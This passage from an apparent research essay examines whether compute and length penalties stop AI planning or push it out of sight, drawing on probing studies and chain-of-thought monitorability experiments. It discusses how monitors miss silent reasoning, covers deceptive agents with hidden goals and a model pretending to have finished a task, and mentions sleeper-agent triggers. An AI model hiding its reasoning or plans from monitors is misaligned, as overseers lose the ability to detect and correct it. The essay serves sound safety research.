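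The claim that displaced optimization is harder to see is strongest for a bundle of heuristics. If the network has no plan, a probe for future moves will find nothing. Researchers may be able to explain each rule without knowing what the rules do together. With arithmetic, they know the correct answer and can check whether the rules produce it. If a bundle steered an agent towards something its developers did not intend, researchers would have no such answer to check against and might have to infer the outcome from the agent's behaviour.

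### What competent behaviour reveals about a world model

Some knowledge can be recovered from an agent's choices without looking inside it. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, proves this for agents that take a goal as input and act to achieve it. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, and that what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. The agent's performance must also be within a set amount of the best possible on a large range of simple goals, such as bringing the environment into a particular state.

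Under these assumptions, the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of how the environment responds to actions. The model must be more accurate if the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals.

An agent's choices can reveal such a model. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and an agent will pull it 100 times. Someone asks the agent to bet on whether the door will open more than *k* times, for different values of *k*. If the agent is competent and bets on "more" whenever *k* is below 70 and against it otherwise, the questioner can infer that the door probably opens on about 70% of pulls, without inspecting the agent's weights.

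*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything about their environment.

The theorem limits what a compute penalty can achieve, because an agent that can still reach a wide range of goals must have a policy that encodes the consequences of its actions, however little it computes. But a giant lookup table with the same policy would encode them too, so the theorem doesn't establish whether an agent searches.

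The theorem also gives no way to discover a hidden goal. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal, and the theorem recovers the world model when the policy and goal are already known. A deceptive agent that achieves every goal it receives because doing so serves some other purpose would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, just as an honest agent would.

### Whether displacement makes planning harder to detect

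Planning inside a network is clearly harder to detect than a tree search outside it. A chess engine can list every position it examines, whereas establishing that Leela's network looks a few moves ahead took several teams and specially chosen puzzles. The important question for compute penalties is whether a tighter limit on computation makes a network's planning harder to find.

The nearest thing to a test is Taufeeque and colleagues' comparison of three Sokoban networks with different amounts of computation. They used the same kind of probe, which reads the direction the agent will push each box.

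| Network | Computation before each move | Probe's score | Levels used to test the probe | Does extra waiting help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three recurrent layers | Three layers, run three times | 86.4% | Hard | Yes |
| One recurrent layer | One layer, run once | 72.3% | Medium | Yes |
| Network with no memory | Nine blocks of layers, run once | 84.5% | Medium | No, because it starts afresh at every step |

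The network with one recurrent layer has the least computation per move, and its plan was the hardest to read, especially for moves far in the future. Its plan may be weaker, or in a form that the probe can't read. A weaker plan is more likely, because the network also plays worse on levels that need long-term planning. That would be at least partly prevention rather than hidden planning. This network also paces, and waiting improves its plan.

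The network with no memory has to make its whole plan in one pass. The probe could still read that plan, but it needed activations from every layer, because a probe on the best single layer scored only 64%. In the recurrent agent that Bush and colleagues studied, a probe on any one layer worked about equally well. A network that plans in one pass may therefore spread its plan out more across its layers, which makes the plan somewhat harder to find.

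These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the networks differ in size and design and researchers tested the probes on different levels. None of the studies trained otherwise identical networks with and without a compute penalty and compared how easily researchers could detect their plans. The experiment that lowered the penalty for waiting came close, but it measured how often the agents stalled and how many levels they solved. A proper test would vary the penalty, keep the design and test levels the same, and compare agents that play equally well. Otherwise, a penalty that made the agents worse at planning could be mistaken for one that hid their plans.

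Detection has needed little computing power so far. Cruz's experiments took two days on a consumer graphics card, and those of Jenner and colleagues took about a day in total on a fast one. Knowing what to look for was harder. Both games have a board, and the networks keep separate activations for each square, so researchers could guess that a plan would consist of moves on those squares. They could also check their guesses against a known solution or the agent's later actions. Researchers looking for a plan to deceive a developer would have no board to guide them, and they would not know in advance which steps the plan would contain.

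Lin and colleagues' method depends less on such guesses, because it extracts features without specifying them beforehand. But it had to be trained on activations from 800 million squares, or about 12.5 million positions, and some of the features were still hard to interpret. Failing to find planning is therefore much weaker evidence than finding it, particularly in a large language model.

A network's goals are harder to identify than its plans. The Sokoban agent's targets are visible on the board, so its planned routes show what it is trying to do in that level, but not what it would pursue if the game changed. Taufeeque and colleagues released their network partly hoping others would use it to learn how to identify a model's goal. Until someone can do that, a developer who finds displaced planning may learn what a model intends to do next without learning what goal the plan serves.

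## What length penalties do to readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out much of their planning, so developers can read it without probing a network's activations. Developers also use compute penalties most often on these models, because long chains of thought are expensive. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes length penalties as a primary strategy for shortening these chains. But a length penalty applies to the readable part of the model's computation. If the work removed from the text continues inside the network, the model plans as much as before and is harder to oversee.

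### How length enters the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest scheme gives a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, subtract something from the score of a correct answer if it is long:

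reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation))

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For illustration, suppose α is 0.4 and correct answers to a problem average 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000.

| Attempt | Length in tokens | Value of σ | Reward |
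|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 3,000 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Correct and average | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correct and long | 6,000 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0 |

Since α is always below 1, a correct answer of any length earns more than a wrong one. The formula also compares the lengths of answers only within the same problem, so if a hard problem needs 10,000 tokens, its answers do not lose reward for being longer than answers to an easy one.

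### Length and accuracy

Arora and Zanette trained a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, for only 100 steps. Its token use then fell most on the easiest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it used about half as many tokens with similar accuracy. On MATH, a harder set, it used 30% fewer and lost about 1% in accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, it used 16% fewer and did slightly better.

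NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) reports larger cuts, with output over 70% shorter and accuracy higher than earlier methods achieved. It uses the crudest penalty available, cutting off any attempt that runs too long. NVIDIA's researchers blame earlier losses of accuracy on poor reinforcement learning, not on the penalty. When their seven-billion-parameter model writes several short answers in parallel, it is 28% more accurate than the DeepSeek model of the same size and finishes sooner. That makes parallel reasoning look more attractive than it did in the mathematics tests where one long chain beat a vote among short ones.

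A badly designed length penalty hurts performance on hard problems. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a uniform penalty on every reasoning step severely lowered a small model's accuracy on tests such as the AIME. A more selective penalty reduced average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 with no loss of accuracy.

Some of the reasoning that a length penalty removes looks like search. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a 2026 write-up by Luc Feron and a co-author, reports Arora and Zanette's finding that their model's average number of backtracks per MATH problem fell from 19.14 to 6.39. A shorter text has less room for backtracking, but Feron and the co-author found in their own training that backtracking also became rarer per token. The longest correct answers contained more backtracking per token than the shortest, so penalizing length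 selected against backtracking. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, however, the rate was about the same with and without a penalty.

### Whether the missing steps stopped or went silent

Some written steps never contributed to the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a probe could read a model's answer from its activations well before the answer appeared in the text. Researchers could also often recover the final choice by making the model answer early. Cutting the rest of such a chain removes only unnecessary text. On tasks where the answer emerges step by step, the text was more informative.

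In other cases the omitted work really stopped. Feron and a co-author gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training with a length penalty, the model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had considered whole paragraphs at once. If it had still been checking every word silently, its accuracy should not have dropped. When they asked it to think step by step, it went back to checking every word.

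A programming test gave a different result. The model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. After heavy length training, it often made the change but left out the remaining functions, which needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function needed editing, performance recovered completely. The model apparently distinguished edits that mattered from text that only needed copying, but a second model that read its reasoning could not detect the decision to leave functions out. This is a small and fairly harmless example of a choice that affects behaviour without appearing in the written reasoning.

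### What models can do without writing

How much planning a model could do without writing it down depends on how much it can do in its layers alone. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many colleagues, including Ryan Greenblatt, measured this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They built on earlier work by Greenblatt, who reported in 2025 that when recent models do mathematics without written reasoning, they do better if the prompt repeats the problem or adds filler tokens.

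Researchers gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning before they answered. They estimated how long a person would need for each question and found the time at which a model succeeds on half the questions. For GPT-5.5, that was about three minutes. As a second measure of difficulty, they used the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time, without writing any reasoning, on questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

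The three-minute figure has doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If that continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They think it is probably too little for complex long-term reasoning about gaining power.

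These numbers are less precise than they look, partly because a language model estimated many of the human times. With only measured times, the doubling period is 349 days, but the interval runs from 166 days to more than five years. Readers of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* pointed out that only one benchmark in the main analysis has tasks longer than half an hour. The researchers replied that including more long tasks, or leaving out any one benchmark, changes the trend little. One reader noted that GPT-5.5 without written reasoning still can't reliably count down while replacing multiples of seven with another word, so its ability to reason silently is very uneven.

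The 1,500-token figure suggests that a frontier model could solve many easy problems without writing any steps, but not most competition problems that take thousands of tokens. Most of the length-penalty experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, which can probably do much less reasoning silently than GPT-5.5. A penalty that makes a small model stop reasoning might therefore lead a large one to keep reasoning without writing it down.

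### How reasoning length affects monitoring

A monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first one's output and looks for misbehaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI published a broad study of how well this works. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. They score it as:

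monitorability = share of real cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest attempts scores 0.855, the product of the two rates, while random guessing scores 0.25. Across OpenAI's models, monitors tended to score higher when the chain of thought was longer. Monitors that saw only short chains, or only a model's actions, generally did badly.

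Guan and colleagues also followed two large reinforcement-learning runs. Monitorability rose early in both and then mostly held steady, though it fell notably in the middle of training GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It broadly followed the amount of reasoning the models wrote. They name length penalties as one reason to expect monitorability to decline. But they varied length mainly by asking the same model to think for more or less time, which doesn't test what happens when training with a length penalty changes the model. Results on that question so far conflict.

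Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the most varied of these tests in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three open models of four to eight billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure. The first was a hard cutoff. The second rewarded a correct answer for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The third, from *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), states a target length in the prompt and penalizes deviations from it.

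To measure faithfulness, Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked whether reading a model's reasoning on one case helps an observer predict its answer on a similar case:

gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is the share of an observer's errors that reading the reasoning eliminates. If an observer is right 80% of the time without the reasoning and 86% with it, the gain is 30%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, training with stated length targets shortened the reasoning by about 70% and cut the gain from 38% to around 21%. But for Qwen3-8B, the reward for relative brevity shortened the reasoning by 65% and raised the gain from about 30% to 33%.

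Most of the losses came from models whose answers had become too inconsistent for anyone to predict well. The original Olmo model, for instance, predicted diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in about 1% of the others. After training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those with borderline glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented borderline glucose as the main risk factor. The drop in consistency points more to worse reasoning than to hidden reasoning, because the answers should have stayed about as consistent as before if the omitted reasoning had continued inside the network.

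Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell that something in the prompt had swayed the model. When the influence was the user's opinion, monitorability never fell by more than 0.08, even with chains up to 70% shorter. When it was a misleading remark in a medical question, monitorability fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but by more than 0.2 for every model at the shortest target length. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop tracked how much training had shortened a model's reasoning relative to its original length more closely than it tracked absolute length, so a developer can't make a penalty safe just by guaranteeing a minimum number of tokens.

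Feron and a co-author got a more favourable result with a similar test, in which a prompt hints at the answer to a multiple-choice question. As a penalty shortened the reasoning, models that followed the hint more often cited it as a reason for their answer. Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, but they counted any text that contained words from the hint. When Feron and the co-author counted only text that gave the hint as a reason, the older models had improved too. Shorter answers already cited the hint more often, but about 59% of the improvement in the most heavily penalized model remained after allowing for length. The researchers could not explain the improvement. Moving the hint to another part of the prompt also changed the results considerably.

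Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two earlier tests that also had conflicting results. One showed no consistent effect on monitorability, and the other showed that monitorability declined in simple artificial tasks.

The one test on a much larger model found a decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) applied a length penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They had another model rate its reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning behind the output), two qualities that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had proposed. After 200 training steps, the combined rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 for graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 for AIME problems.

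Anwar and colleagues then trained the model further, rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the output that followed it. On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the token savings. On the harder AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost rating and kept 73% of the savings.

Much of the conflict may come from how much the tests require a model to write. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model can admit to following a suggestion in one sentence, whereas explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. A length penalty leaves room for that one sentence, but a plan with many steps is more like the diagnosis, so the good results on hints are weak evidence that a monitor could still follow such a plan. None of these experiments tested long tasks in which an agent might form one.

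OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on chains of thought and has promised to report monitorability results for future reasoning models. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* found that many developers of open models don't disclose how much of this pressure they apply.

### Why hard tasks may keep reasoning visible

A more reassuring reading of this evidence is that if a task is too hard to do silently, a penalty that removes the written steps will make the model fail before it makes the model opaque. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring is reliable when a model needs its chain of thought to do the task. Dhoot repeated their experiment on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but they followed hints that required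 computation barely more often than chance.

The results on hard problems fit this, both on the AIME with a uniform penalty on every step and in the earlier graph-colouring experiment. The trends also favour written reasoning so far. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks that models do with a chain of thought, about half the doubling time for silent reasoning. So although models are getting better at silent reasoning, it accounts for a shrinking share of what they can do.

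Monitoring a model's written reasoning protects against elaborate plans much better than against simple misbehaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model's tools fail and it can either admit this or pretend to have finished. Guan and colleagues found cases that their monitors could not detect, probably because such a lie takes no reasoning. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that whether a model needs written steps depends on the model as well as the task, so evidence of safety for one model does not carry over to the next.

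According to the same replication, models often write out steps they don't need, but training pressure could stop them from doing so. A length penalty discourages those steps, so it could make easy tasks harder to monitor well before it affects performance on hard ones.

### Penalizing only unreadable computation

If computation tends to move to wherever it is penalized least, developers could penalize the computation that happens between one token and the next and leave written tokens unpenalized, so that a model that needs to plan would do it in text. This approach aims to make models' search visible and gives up the original hope that a penalty would stop it.

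Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*, turned the idea into a training method. They added small components at every fifth layer that can stop the computation for the current token and pass the result straight to the output. They first taught the model to stop when its prediction was already close to the one it would make after all its layers. They then used this reward:

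reward = task score − λ × (average layer at which the model stops) − β × (drift from the original model)

The second term penalises depth per token, but nothing penalises the number of tokens. Suppose a 30-layer model can solve a problem in 200 tokens at full depth or in 400 tokens at an average depth of 24 layers. The second way takes 9,600 layer steps instead of 6,000, but it earns a higher reward because more of the work passes through readable text.

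The first results are modest. On questions about what characters in a story believe, the share of layers Qwen3-4B used per token fell from 98% to about 95%, while its accuracy rose from 47% to 55–60%. Larger cuts may be difficult. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a longer account of the project, describes a smaller model that skipped 22.4% of its layers after the first stage of training. Its coherence score fell from 8.9 out of 10 to 1.1. When it skipped 6.4%, it scored 7.5. Pavlova and colleagues have not yet tested whether the method makes models easier to monitor.

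Developers could get a similar effect by choosing a smaller model and letting it think for longer. Guan and colleagues found that this can match the ability of a larger model at low effort and make the reasoning easier to monitor, but it uses more computation in total. They call the extra computation a monitorability tax. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* objects that some work, such as recalling facts, is much more efficient inside the network than in text, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to make up for a small model. This is the argument for penalizing computation token by token, which lets a model use its full depth when it has to.

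The proposal assumes that the model uses the extra text to reach its answer. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* warns that a model might instead write filler that only resembles reasoning. The reward penalizes average depth, so it does not rule this out. In the example, a model could keep its original 200 tokens at full depth, add 200 trivial ones that stop at layer 18, and reach the same average of 24. To detect such filler, developers would have to alter the written steps and check whether the answers change.

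It also assumes that developers will keep the penalty on written tokens low, although they adopted length penalties because tokens are expensive. Skipping layers saves some money, and the project's researchers hope this will make the method attractive. But running 95% of the layers instead of 98% saves only enough to cover about 3% more tokens. Developers would also have to keep their models reasoning in text. Sheffield and colleagues want AI companies to disclose how much serial computation their designs allow outside readable text, which would at least show whether they were moving away from readable reasoning.

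Finally, the method can only bring out reasoning that needs many layers. A response that training has stored, like the one a date in the prompt triggered in *Sleeper Agents*, may need very few layers. A model could produce that response under this penalty without writing its reasons.
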